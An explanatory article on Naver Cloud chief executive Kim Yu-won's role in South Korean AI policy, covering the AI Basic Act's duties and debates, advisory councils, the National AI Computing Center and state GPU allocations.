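# Kim Yu-won on South Korean AI policy and the AI Basic Act

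## Who Kim Yu-won is and how he takes part in AI policy

Kim Yu-won (김유원, born 1971) is a South Korean statistician and the chief executive of Naver Cloud, the computing and artificial intelligence subsidiary of the internet company Naver. Naver Cloud develops HyperCLOVA X, a family of Korean language models, and supplies computing and software to Korean public bodies. Kim has said fairly little about policy, but most of what South Korea decides about AI affects his business. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. This framework law regulates firms like his and commits the state to promoting them. The government pays for scarce computing hardware and chooses who may use it. Officials, rivals and critics disagree about which technology ought to count as Korean.

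Kim studied computational statistics at Seoul National University and stayed for a master's degree and a doctorate in statistics. According to KoreaWho's *Kim Yu-won* (2025), he also worked as a visiting professor at the University of Minnesota. He joined Naver, then called NHN, in December 2006 as head of its data information centre. He ran data teams there until 2022, apart from four years at NHN Entertainment between 2013 and 2017. In July 2022 Naver announced that he would become co-chief executive of Naver Cloud in September, alongside Park Weon-gi, who had led the company since 2014. On 30 December the board made Kim sole chief executive for the new year.

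Choi reported in *Naver Cloud to Lead Global Growth Under Sole CEO Kim Yuwon* that, from the start of 2023, Naver folded its AI unit Clova, its translation service Papago, its office software Naver Works and its browser Whale into Naver Cloud. Kim had arrived to help run a cloud-hosting business, and within four months he was also responsible for Naver's AI.

English-language pages spell his name in several ways. Naver's older releases use Kim Yoo-won, some newspapers use Kim Yuwon, and Yoo Won Kim also appears.

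### What Naver Cloud sells, and its four roles

Naver Cloud dates from May 2009, according to its corporate profile (NAVER Cloud, 2023). Its basic business is renting computers to customers such as firms and ministries, which run their databases and programs on them over the internet instead of buying their own. Naver keeps these machines in large data centres, the best known of which are in Chuncheon and Sejong.

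The important machines for AI are those with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images that carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a language model takes enormous numbers of these calculations, so companies and governments now compete to buy GPUs. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write computer code. Naver Cloud offers HyperCLOVA X to companies and government institutions to build their own services on. It also sells ready-made software such as Naver Works, which began as a business messenger. Naver's enterprise segment, centred on Naver Cloud, took in 153.7 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, up 21 per cent, according to *네이버 엔터프라이즈 부문, 2분기 매출 21%↑…AI 인프라 성장 속도* (한, 2026).

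The company meets the state in four roles. It is regulated under the AI Basic Act because it builds large models and sells AI services. It receives public support, for instance in a government project to build a cyber security AI model, where Naver Cloud leads a consortium and the state contributes GPUs. It is also a contractor. When Naver executives met Chilean officials in the summer of 2026, they presented two products already used in the Korean public sector: Naver Works, a work-management platform for the whole of government, and CLOVA CareCall, an AI service that telephones people to ask how they are (박, 2026, *'李 순방 동행' 팀네이버, 브라질 SDC·TDC 경영진과 회동*). Finally, it advises the officials who write the rules and place the orders, through industry bodies.

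In practice the roles overlap. On 17 September 2026 Kim gave a keynote at Cyber Summit Korea, a conference that the National Intelligence Service organised with the National Security Research Institute. According to 방 (2026), in *네이버클라우드 "보안에 연간 400억 투자...앞으로 더 늘릴 것"*, he called the security model infrastructure for national competitiveness, more than a project to make a product. He also wanted results that companies had field-tested, through ties with smaller firms, to feed into policy and from there into technology and services. Kim heads a firm that receives state GPUs for a project, and he was telling a state audience how policy should learn from projects of that kind. He did so openly and may well be right, but his company has an interest in the subject of his advice, which affects how much weight to give it.

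### The Hyperscale AI Promotion Council

Kim's most formal role in policy began on 29 June 2023, when the Korea Software Industry Association (KOSA) launched the Hyperscale AI Promotion Council. ("Hyperscale AI" was the usual Korean term for very large models.) The council began with 105 member companies, from large technology groups to start-ups. At a founders' meeting in April, they had elected Naver Cloud and LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, as co-chairs. About 90 guests attended the launch at 1784, Naver's second headquarters, where Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, gave a congratulatory speech. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, also attended.

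NAVER said in its launch announcement that the council would strengthen the foundation for developing hyperscale AI, create services and expand the market for them, and discuss regulatory improvements that would make business easier. NAVER did not name a specific rule that needed improving, and the AI Basic Act passed eighteen months later.

Kim's own statement that day was narrower and did not mention regulation. He promised to collect AI companies' concerns in one place, work on solving their problems and help them build services together. He also said Naver Cloud would combine HyperCLOVA X with other members' technology to "maintain sovereignty in the global AI competition". Kim probably expected regulation to come up, since he would be hearing complaints from 105 companies, but it would be a mistake to quote the council's regulatory aim as something he said.

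The sovereignty in his statement is part of what Koreans now usually call sovereign AI. BizHankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* defines this as a country independently developing and running AI that understands and reflects its own language, culture, institutions and values. People disagree about how much of the hardware, model and data must be made domestically for AI to count as sovereign.

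The sources differ on whether Kim or his company co-chaired the council. In NAVER's English text, Kim speaks "as a co-chair of the council". *Launch of the Ultra-Large AI Promotion Council… Naver Cloud "Securing AI Sovereignty"*, in The Asia Business Daily, describes him as speaking for a co-chair company. The second reading fits the April election, when the members chose two organisations, and Kim spoke as the head of one of them.

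### Seats on later advisory bodies

On 4 April 2024 the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers most state AI programmes, launched the AI Strategy High-Level Council to bring ministries and private experts together. The ministry made the Promotion Council the new body's external advisory group and expected it to collect proposals on issues such as public investment and support, according to Smart City Korea's *Government launches 'AI Strategy Highest Level Council'* (2024). Naver Cloud, a founding co-chair of the Promotion Council, therefore had an indirect route to the ministry's main AI forum.

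Naver's seat on that forum went to Choi Soo-yeon, chief executive of the parent company, who joined alongside the heads of Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. Kim is not among the founding members listed in KED Global's *Korean big tech firms join Korea's AI strategy council* (2024). The High-Level Council also had a legal subcommittee of 20 specialists, and at its first meeting some speakers called for the National Assembly to pass the AI Basic Act before the session ended. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* does not mention Kim or Naver Cloud in its account of that meeting.

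President Yoon Suk Yeol then set up and chaired the Presidential Committee on AI, which had thirty private members and first met on 26 September 2024. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) names the vice chair and the subcommittee heads. Most were academics, and none came from Naver Cloud. This is weak evidence about whether Kim was a member, since the announcement did not include the full membership.

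Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, turned the committee into the National AI Strategy Committee by a decree of 4 September 2025. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *'AI 컨트롤타워' 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), the committee grew from 45 members to 50 and from one vice chair to three, the private vice chair's post became full-time, and the committee gained powers to coordinate ministries and check whether they deliver. The press has not named Kim among the new committee's officers either.

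Naver Cloud had another person, Ha Jung-woo, to speak on AI policy. Ha, a computer scientist who joined Naver in 2015, ran the company's AI Innovation Center and led the development of HyperCLOVA X. While at the firm, he also directed an AI and data division at a presidential committee, according to SEMICON Korea's speaker biography, *Jung-Woo Ha*. He sometimes attended more than 40 events in a month and was known as the industry's representative voice, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*. Officials who heard Naver Cloud's views on AI policy in those years probably heard them from Ha, which may be one reason Kim's own record is so thin.

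### From the companies into government

On 15 June 2025 President Lee appointed Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI. Later that month he nominated Bae as minister of science and ICT, and Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of Naver, as minister for small firms and start-ups. Bae had come almost straight from the industry's policy work. His official career summary, republished by the Austrian science ministry (BMBWF) as *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (2026), lists a place on the national AI committee in 2024 and, in 2025, the chair of the AI policy committee at KOSA, the association that founded the Promotion Council. Two years after the launch at Naver's headquarters, Bae, who had headed the other co-chair organisation, was running the ministry that administers the AI Basic Act.

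Ha left the presidential office on 28 April 2026 to run for parliament in Busan. Critics, including a ruling party official, complained that he was leaving when the government should have been speeding up its AI plans (Yi, 2026, *Korea's top AI official set for parliament run*). He lost by 1,382 votes (The Korea Times, 2026, *Han stages comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory*). On 30 August, Lee brought him back as full-time vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee. Ha had previously served as the committee's secretary and led its early policy design (김, 2026, *하정우, 국가AI전략위 상근부위원장으로…"산적한 AI 현안 단계적 해결"*). In his inaugural address the next day, he said he wanted the committee to connect the private sector's capacity for innovation with the government's capacity for policy (권, 2026, *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 취임…"AI 대전환 구심점"*).

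Three people now direct AI policy together, and 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, describes how they are expected to divide the work. Lee Hae-min, a former lawmaker who spent much of her career at Google, coordinates the ministries from the presidential office. Ha works on longer-term strategy with industry and universities. Bae, who is now also a deputy prime minister, carries out the programmes, including the state's GPU purchases, its contest for domestic AI models and the planned National AI Computing Center. Two of the three come from the organisations that co-chaired the council in 2023.

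The reasoning for these appointments, as quoted in Asia News Network's *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*, was that AI cannot advance without the private sector, so the government needs experts from companies. Probably few Koreans had run the development of a very large language model, and Naver and LG were obvious places to look for them. The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon* mentions a worry at the time that ministers from the AI industry might neglect basic science and telecommunications. The appointments mean that the people who decide on models and GPUs know Kim's company well, one of them from working there. This is not evidence that Naver Cloud gained a favour or that Kim influenced the choices, and Bae came from a competitor. Kim also has access of his own, and travelled to South America in the president's business delegation in July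 2026.

### How far the record is his own

Most of Kim's recorded words come from keynotes, press events and company releases, where he tends to mention policy only in passing. Such remarks can be revealing, but they carry less weight than a considered position on a bill. In November 2025, amid talk of an AI bubble, he told reporters that what counts is whether the technology produces economic and social value, according to BizHankook's *The Core is the Value Created by Technology*. His slides for a June 2025 lecture to Korea's university council, 김 (2025), *AI가 이끄는 기술 패러다임 전환과 대학의 혁신 전략*, open with the Nobel prizes for AI-related work and some sample prompts for making videos.

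Company texts need even more care. Kim spoke at Naver's developer conference in February 2023. Naver's write-up of the speech, *A World Where AI Becomes Everyone's Competitive Edge* (2023), is dated 27 February but describes the unveiling of HyperCLOVA X in August 2023 and the opening of the Sejong data centre that November, so Naver must have revised it later. Its passage on "sovereign cloud", meaning cloud services that run from a local data centre and comply with that country's regulations, is therefore good evidence of what Naver wanted to say by the end of the year, but poor evidence of the words Kim used on stage.

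The Promotion Council has also published positions, including a report on AI infrastructure that treats hardware, networks, software, governance and energy as parts of one platform, as described in Venture Square's *The Super-Large AI Promotion Council Publishes a Report on Advancing AI Infrastructure*. The council has more than a hundred members, some of them Naver Cloud's competitors, and has to settle on positions they can all accept, so Kim may want more than it proposes or something different. His views are harder to separate from Naver Cloud's. When Kim speaks as chief executive, he normally gives the company's view, but a statement by Choi, by Ha in his Naver years or by an unnamed press officer is not Kim's just because he runs the subsidiary. After the South American trip, for example, the executive the press quoted was Choi.

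## The AI Basic Act: promotion and regulation

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* (Choi, 2025) describes overwhelming support from both main parties during the crisis over President Yoon's declaration of martial law. (Choi Kyoung-jin is a law professor at Gachon University, not Naver's chief executive.) The date that English-language accounts sometimes give for the law, 21 January 2025, is the day it was promulgated.

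The current list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes seventeen on building up the industry and six on companies' duties regarding transparency, safety and high-impact AI. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawmakers often say 80 to 90 per cent of the Act is promotion. That is about right as the share of articles that place no such duties on companies, but it is a poor measure of the burden, since one article on labelling affects every company with a chatbot.

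### What the state promises

The government must write a master plan for AI every three years. The plan for 2026 to 2028 is the National AI Strategy Committee's (국가인공지능전략위원회) *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Regulatory reform is one of its twelve areas of work, alongside computing, talent and models. 김 and 오마르 (2025) explain in *통합적 접근의 명암* that when the committee recommends a change in the law, the ministry concerned must draw up a plan for making it.

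When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024) named research, training data and data centres as the main objects of support. Article 13 lets the state fund research projects. Article 15 has the ministry run a single platform for training data, which private companies can generally use for free, though the government may set fees in some cases. Article 25 covers AI data centres, with particular help for small firms and research institutes building or using them. Other articles support start-ups, test sites, exports and the recruitment of foreign specialists. They mostly authorise ministries to spend, so what a company receives depends on budgets and programmes. Article 17 also requires the government to consider smaller firms first, which gives a company of Naver Cloud's size lower priority.

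The Assembly passed an amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. The amendment combined nine bills, largely to give a legal basis to things the government had already announced, according to MLex (2025). It wrote the committee's new name into the Act and, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes, added a definition of training data. Some of it applied from 22 January 2026. The ministry scheduled the rest for 21 July, along with a decree setting out the details.

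According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the July part adds a requirement that state bodies give priority to AI products when they buy goods or services. It also allows the state to pay some or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them. Universities and companies may set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission and public support.

For Naver Cloud, the purchasing rule probably matters most. Under the draft decree of May 2026, a product qualifies for the state's preference if the Korea AI·Software Industry Association confirms that it uses AI, or if the ministry designates it. The association is KOSA, the Promotion Council's parent body, under a newer name. The industry's own association would therefore decide which products qualify, but its only test is whether a product uses AI, which leaves fairly little room for favouritism.

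### What companies must do

The duties fall on "AI business operators". The term covers developers, who build and supply AI, and deployers, who use a developer's AI in their own products or services. Customers have no duties. Shin & Kim point out in their guide to the law in force that one company can come under several sets of rules at once.

An operator that offers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, must tell users in advance that the service uses it and must mark the output as AI-generated. A watermark that only a machine can read is enough for ordinary output, but a deepfake needs a notice that people can clearly recognise. The operator can skip some or all of these steps where the use of AI is obvious or where it uses the system only for its own internal work.

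Article 32 adds safety duties for very large models. The threshold is a total of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, over a model's training. Lee mistakenly gives it as operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach it. The duties apply only if the model also uses the most advanced AI technology and is likely to affect people's basic rights widely and seriously. Its operator must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for managing them and send the results to the ministry.

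The AI Basic Act treats a system as high-impact only if it is used in certain areas and could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, school assessment, and judgements about individuals such as hiring and loans. The government can add more by decree.

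Operators must check whether a product counts as high-impact AI before they offer it. If they are unsure, they can ask the ministry, which would answer within 30 days under the draft decree of November 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*. An operator of high-impact AI needs a risk management plan, a way to explain results, measures to protect users and a person who supervises the system. It must keep records of all this for five years and publish the main points, including the supervisor's name and contact details. Assessing the effect on basic rights is optional, but state buyers give preference to products that have been assessed.

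The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. An operator can be fined for failing to give advance notice, and a large foreign operator for failing to appoint a representative in Korea. An operator that omits required labels or high-impact safeguards is first ordered to correct the problem, and risks a fine if it ignores the order. The day before the Act took effect, the ministry announced that it would hold back fines for at least a year and investigate only exceptional cases such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The duties are already law, but few companies are likely to be fined before late January 2027.

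### The same model as a chatbot and as a loan screener

If Naver Cloud offered the public a general chatbot built on HyperCLOVA X, it would be both developer and deployer of a generative AI service. It would have to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, unless the product's name or the screen makes that plain, and mark the chatbot's output. It would also have to check whether the service is high-impact, which a chatbot for everyday questions normally would not be. The safety duties would apply only if the underlying model met all three conditions in Article 32.

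If a bank uses the same model to score loan applicants, the high-impact rules apply because loan assessment is on the high-impact list. The bank has to tell applicants about the AI, be able to explain its results, assign someone to supervise it, and keep and publish the required records.

Naver Cloud's share of the work is less clear. If it sells a finished loan-screening product, it supplies high-impact AI itself and has the same kinds of duty as the bank. If it only provides access to a general model and the bank builds the rest, the bank ought to do most of the work, because it knows the applicants and makes the decision.

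The American technology trade body CCIA (2025) complained that the Act and its draft decree used the term "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of deployers, and to define "user" as the final recipient of the service, not a company that builds the AI into its own service. Separating the duties is sensible, even if the request comes from an interested party, because a developer can document how it trained a model but cannot supervise the loan officers at a bank that uses it.

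Similar questions arise with Naver Cloud's customers. According to BizHankook, it works with Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, and both energy and nuclear safety are on the list of high-impact areas. An assistant that summarises memos for the company's engineers would probably fall outside the high-impact rules, but they would cover software that helped to run a reactor.

### What Kim and Ha have said

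Searches of the Korean-language press found no direct statement by Kim on the AI Basic Act before or after its passage, including since enforcement began. He had a chance to comment on 6 November 2025, when he took questions from reporters at Naver's annual conference six days before the ministry opened its draft decree to public comment. He called for bold investment and welcomed how companies and the government had come together, but BizHankook reported no comment from him on the coming rules.

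In the slides for his June 2025 university lecture, Kim calls AI a national strategic asset and does not mention the Act either. He presents four open Korean datasets on bias, sensitive questions and social values, which Naver helped build with the stated aim of making AI safer. He cites regulation as a reason customers in government, finance, education and health care want a local cloud provider. This point concerns the cloud market and does not indicate support for or opposition to the Act.

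The closest evidence from inside Kim's company is a speech Ha Jung-woo gave at a National Assembly seminar on 31 July 2024, while he still worked there. Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo* reports that Ha asked for a basic law on AI and argued that competition between companies had become competition between nations. He cited France, whose start-up Mistral was giving it influence abroad, including in Africa. Ha wanted the Assembly to prepare the basic law carefully, which he expected to take a long time. He suggested that it could quickly pass separate laws in the meantime to promote the AI industry and teach people about AI.

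The bill Ha backed covered trust as well as promotion, so he was not asking lawmakers to give up on regulation. But his fallback covered only promotion and education, so he evidently did not want industry support to wait for agreement on the rules. The Assembly passed the support and the rules together five months later. The speech is good evidence of what Ha thought, and some evidence of what Naver Cloud was content to have its best-known AI expert say in public. Naver or the Promotion Council may also have filed comments on the draft decree, which would be better evidence of the company's position than a speech from 2024.

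### The request for a delay

Businesses had mixed views of the Act. 전 (2025), in a paper for the free-market Center for Free Enterprise, found that companies welcomed clearer legal standards and the prospect of more support, but feared that a vague definition of high-impact AI would cover too much. The Korea Internet Corporations Association was more critical. Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* describes a paper on "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", which the association's research institute published five days after the vote.

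The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, made the argument at a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025. He wanted the promotional articles to go ahead while the regulatory ones came in gradually, after a grace period of two to three years. According to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, he argued that South Korea would be the first country to put a law of this kind fully into force, so its companies could not learn from anyone else's experience. He also said that it was unclear exactly what "high-impact" meant, a worry Choi shared at the same hearing, and that the exemptions from labelling seemed too narrow. He further objected that officials could inspect a company's premises on the basis of a complaint alone, which a competitor might file in bad faith.

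This case is reasonable, and it is strongest for small companies. According to Lee, the group Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups in December 2025, and 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply. The Act makes no allowance for size, and a start-up without lawyers may well struggle to work out which category it belongs to, while Naver Cloud is much better placed to do so.

The ministry partly accepted the association's request, giving at least one year instead of two or three. It also limited investigations to exceptional cases, which dealt with most of the worry about malicious complaints for the time being. A longer delay would have given companies more time to prepare but would not have defined high-impact AI for them. It would also have postponed safeguards for people denied a job or a loan by an AI system. Ten days before the Act took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before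 the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported growing support for starting to enforce the law while debating amendments.

### Praise for one half of the law

The American think tank ITIF approves of the Act's promotional half but would rewrite much of the rest. The English edition of its study, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), criticises the Act for "broad definitions, rigid research and development (R&D) mandates, and blunt regulatory triggers". ITIF argues that because one law contains both support and regulation, bad rules can undo the benefits of the support.

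In their study, Kim and Omar say they think the Act's definition of an AI system could cover a statistical model in a spreadsheet. They would drop mandatory labels, because watermarks are fragile and can give people false confidence. They suggest replacing the labels with voluntary standards for recording where content comes from and with rules against specific harms such as online harassment. They would also drop the compute threshold, since compute does not reliably predict risk, and have the country's AI Safety Institute test systems after release. For high-impact AI, they want ministries to require measurable results instead of paperwork.

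The last proposal is their best. A limit on wrongful refusals would help a loan applicant more than a risk plan on a website, although a regulator would still need records to check whether a bank had kept to the limit. Their argument against labels is weaker. Labels are useful because most people who publish AI-made content have no reason to hide that fact, even though a fraudster will remove a watermark or never add one. The rules now in force partly answer their objection on computing power, because a model must meet two other conditions as well. Testing after release is a good idea, but some harm may come before the test, and the state could also act before release.

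ITIF also wants support to go to companies of every size, without priority for small firms. It argues that large firms need help with expensive research and expansion abroad. Large suppliers such as Naver Cloud would gain from this change, but there is no record of whether Kim wants it.

### Protection for people affected by AI

Critics on the other side think the Act does too little. In *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, the labour researcher 양 (2025) places it between the European model, which stresses basic rights, and the American one, which stresses industry, and finds that it leans towards industry. 양 objects that it contains nothing on social security and wants the decrees to cover it. Welfare offices already use AI to monitor older people's health and to look for fraud. APC (2025), a report with the Korean digital rights group Jinbonet, raises concerns about privacy and consent in such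 programmes.

양 overstates the point a little. The high-impact list includes public bodies' decisions about whether someone qualifies for a service, which ought to cover many welfare decisions. But the safeguards for a person who loses a benefit, such as a supervisor and a risk plan, operate inside the agency and don't amount to a right to have the decision changed.

Lee bases the criticism on enforcement, arguing that the maximum fine is too small to matter to a large company. The European Union's law allows fines of up to 35 million euros. The national human rights commission warned that the decree's vagueness would probably leave gaps. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Lee thinks the Act would do nothing for the victims except require a label on the images.

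That is true of the AI Basic Act, but other laws also apply. Lee also notes that under a separate law, making sexual deepfakes with intent to distribute them carries up to five years in prison. 양 explains that the Personal Information Protection Act gives people some rights to know about and consent to the use of AI on their data. The more serious gap concerns ordinary decisions that cause someone a loss but involve no crime.

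On 2 September 2026 the ruling-party lawmaker Cha Ji-ho and eleven colleagues introduced a bill aimed at this gap. It would give everyone the right to have an AI system's judgement explained, to object to it and have it reviewed, and to seek redress, 김 reported. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and could order corrections.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)* also questions whether citizens and workers have a meaningful say in a policy built around speed and competitiveness. The January 2026 amendment partly addresses this concern by requiring the government to let people who have difficulty using AI take part in making policy. The draft decree includes job seekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the capital region in this group, but workers do not qualify merely because their employer uses AI to evaluate them.

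### The arguments of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 Ha chaired the meeting at which the National AI Strategy Committee set out how the state should legislate on AI. In about 29 months, members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mention AI, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, the committee decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws, or adjust the decrees, before they propose new laws. It wants to clarify companies' existing duties without adding new ones. Defence and national security will probably get their own law because the Act does not cover them, and AI data centres may get one too.

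Ten days later, at a public seminar in Seoul, the lawyer Kang Ji-won showed how much still needed clarifying. Her main example, as 김 reported, was a bank that builds its own AI to screen loans. The Act applies to companies that "provide" AI. The bank could argue that it provides loans and merely uses AI in-house, so it has no duty even to tell applicants about the AI. Without saying that this reading was correct, Kang wanted the government to rule it out, because people who do not know that an AI system assessed them can hardly challenge the result.

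She gave similar examples. The list includes loans, but it is unclear whether it covers insurance premiums or automated investing. It includes hiring, but perhaps not other decisions about staff. If an employee makes the final decision after looking at an AI system's score, someone has to work out how much the score influenced it. She said some companies are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers without being legally high-impact.

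The committee's approach suits most of these complaints because the ministry could settle many of them through a decree or guidance, or ask the Assembly for a short amendment. The bank's argument is the most urgent. If it succeeded, a bank that bought a screening product from Naver Cloud might have to tell applicants about the AI, while a bank that used its own model would not, even though applicants at both would face the same risk.

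Redress is harder to fix this way. Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that the Act does not adequately address compensation or how developers and operators should share the blame. He expects these gaps to become a bigger problem as AI agents carry out whole tasks on their own, and wants companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also wants the government to assess the effects of any new rule before legislating.

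Cha's bill would create a separate law, which the committee would rather avoid. The committee does allow for fast legislation where AI misuse threatens people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing laws are inadequate. Its framework is a guide for ministries, however, and members of the Assembly can still pass the bill.

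## State support for computing and data

The AI Basic Act lets the state support data centres and training data, but most of the money for computing comes through separate programmes. Naver Cloud takes part in several of the largest. At his press conference on 6 November 2025, Kim spoke about what AI needs. A few days earlier, the American chip maker Nvidia had announced large Korean orders, including 60,000 GPUs for Naver.

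### Chips, buildings and cheap electricity

Kim called for bold investment because, in his view, nobody can stop the rise of AI, and anyone who wants to gain from it rather than merely get through it needs GPUs and infrastructure. He said in The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud* that even 60,000 GPUs would not be enough for Naver. The company needs them for its own language model, AI features in its services and models for particular industries.

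He did not ask the state to pay for any of this. According to BizHankook, he said Naver itself planned to invest more than it had in the past. He welcomed cooperation with the government in general terms, but that does not show he wanted a particular subsidy.

He also warned that chips are useless without somewhere to put them. If all 60,000 arrived overnight, Naver would still have to find data centres for them. The planned National AI Computing Center is to have 40 megawatts of power for 15,000 chips, or about 2.7 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 60,000 GPUs would need about 160 megawatts. Naver's data centre in Sejong has a supply of 135 megawatts, which Naver can expand to 270, according to its technical leader Ryu Jun-seok (최, 2026, *류준석 네이버클라우드 기술리더 "GPU 확보 다음은 효율적 운영·확장"*).

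In BizHankook's machine-translated English version, Kim described it as patriotic to provide stable infrastructure and keep electricity costs a little below those of other countries. He applied this to the National AI Computing Center too, where he saw the task as building GPU infrastructure that both the government and companies could rely on. His company's consortium had submitted a bid for that project two weeks earlier. He did not explain how the electricity would become cheaper. An operator can save power through better cooling or a better site without making anyone else pay, but if the state sets a lower tariff for data centres, other customers or taxpayers make up the difference.

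### The National AI Computing Center

In its plan of 20 February 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT told the presidential AI committee that the country had far too little computing power to develop high-performance models. It estimated that Korean models were more than a year behind the best American ones. A follow-up document of April 2025 sets out the government's three-stage response. The government would immediately rent GPUs from Korean companies. By the first half of 2026, it would add the equivalent of 18,000 advanced GPUs, partly in a new supercomputer for researchers. The computing centre would open around 2027.

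The state wanted the centre to be built by a special purpose company, set up for this single project and owned by public and private shareholders. Under the original terms, public bodies would have held 51 per cent and could have required the private partners to buy them out later. The centre was also supposed to raise its share of Korean AI chips in stages, to as much as half by 2030.

No company bid in May 2025 or when the ministry tried again between 2 and 13 June. The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row* attributes this to heavy liability and uncertain profits. Companies would have invested in the centre and run it without controlling it, and might then have had to buy the state's shares in a loss-making business.

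The chip target added to the risk. Korean companies make neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed specifically for AI, but the government had already cut a programme to develop them for data centres from 940.5 billion won to 403.1 billion. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Replacing GPUs Is Not Easy*, the chips had performed below expectations, and reviewers found no plan for obtaining any that could train models. A centre half full of such chips might have been of little use to a customer who wanted to train a large model. Kim was cautious, saying that Naver was testing chips from the Korean start-up FuriosaAI and other companies and would use them if they performed well. He also thought that chip makers needed trials in real use, which a national centre could provide without a quota.

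The ministry gave way on most of this. It cut the public share to below 30 per cent and dropped both the buy-out clause and the required share of Korean chips. Bizhankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid* describes the new terms as significantly relaxed. The third tender ran from 8 September to 21 October 2025 and drew one bid, from a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company. The consortium, which included Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT and Samsung Electronics, proposed a site called Solaseado in Haenam, at the south-western tip of the country.

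The ministry had only one bidder, so it could not compare offers, but it examined this one for several months. It assessed the technology and the policy plan first, then the finances, and signed the final agreements on 11 May 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project*. The joint company, KOACC, launched on 10 June. Samsung SDS owns 30 per cent of it, the government 29 per cent and Kim's company, Naver Cloud, 26.1 per cent, according to 장 (2026), *국가AI컴퓨팅센터, 닻 올렸다*. KOACC's first chief executive is a former finance chief of Samsung SDS, which will lead the centre's construction and operation.

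Construction of the centre began on 3 August 2026. Kim attended the ceremony, but the head of Samsung SDS spoke for the shareholders, according to ZDNet Korea's report from the site. The centre is to cost about 2.5 trillion won and open in 2028 with 15,000 GPUs and Korean NPUs. It is intended for start-ups, small firms, universities and research institutes, and the partners are considering vouchers and discounts for them. A Samsung SDS data centre will provide some computing in 2027. Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026) describes both the type and number of chips as open to revision.

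iNews24's local report mentions a second stage, with another 40 megawatts and 50,000 GPUs by 2030. That would leave only 1.6 kilowatts per chip, well below the first stage's 2.7, although new generations of GPUs have tended to use more power. Fifty thousand was also the government's target for the whole country in 2025, so the report may have confused the two.

### The GPUs that the state buys

In 2025, without waiting for the centre, the government set aside about 1.46 trillion won for some 13,000 GPUs and chose three cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to install and run them. Under the April plan, the companies would buy the chips with public money, and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a public body, would own them. Each company makes most of its GPUs available for public projects and can use the rest itself. *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative*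 (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, gives the division for the first round.

In June 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice, a smaller company, for a second round. They will install 9,704 newer GPUs for 2.08 trillion won, according to MLex's *Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS, Elice selected* (2026). Naver Cloud will install 4,120 of these, or 42 per cent, including half of the most advanced chips, Nvidia's Vera Rubin. The company announced that it may use 1,576 GPUs itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*.

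| Round | Company | GPUs | For public projects | For the company's own use |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | NHN Cloud | 7,656 | 6,120 | 1,536 (20%) |
| 2025 | Naver Cloud | 3,056 | 2,296 | 760 (25%) |
| 2025 | Kakao | 2,424 | 2,040 | 384 (16%) |
| 2026 | Naver Cloud | 4,120 | 2,544 | 1,576 (38%) |

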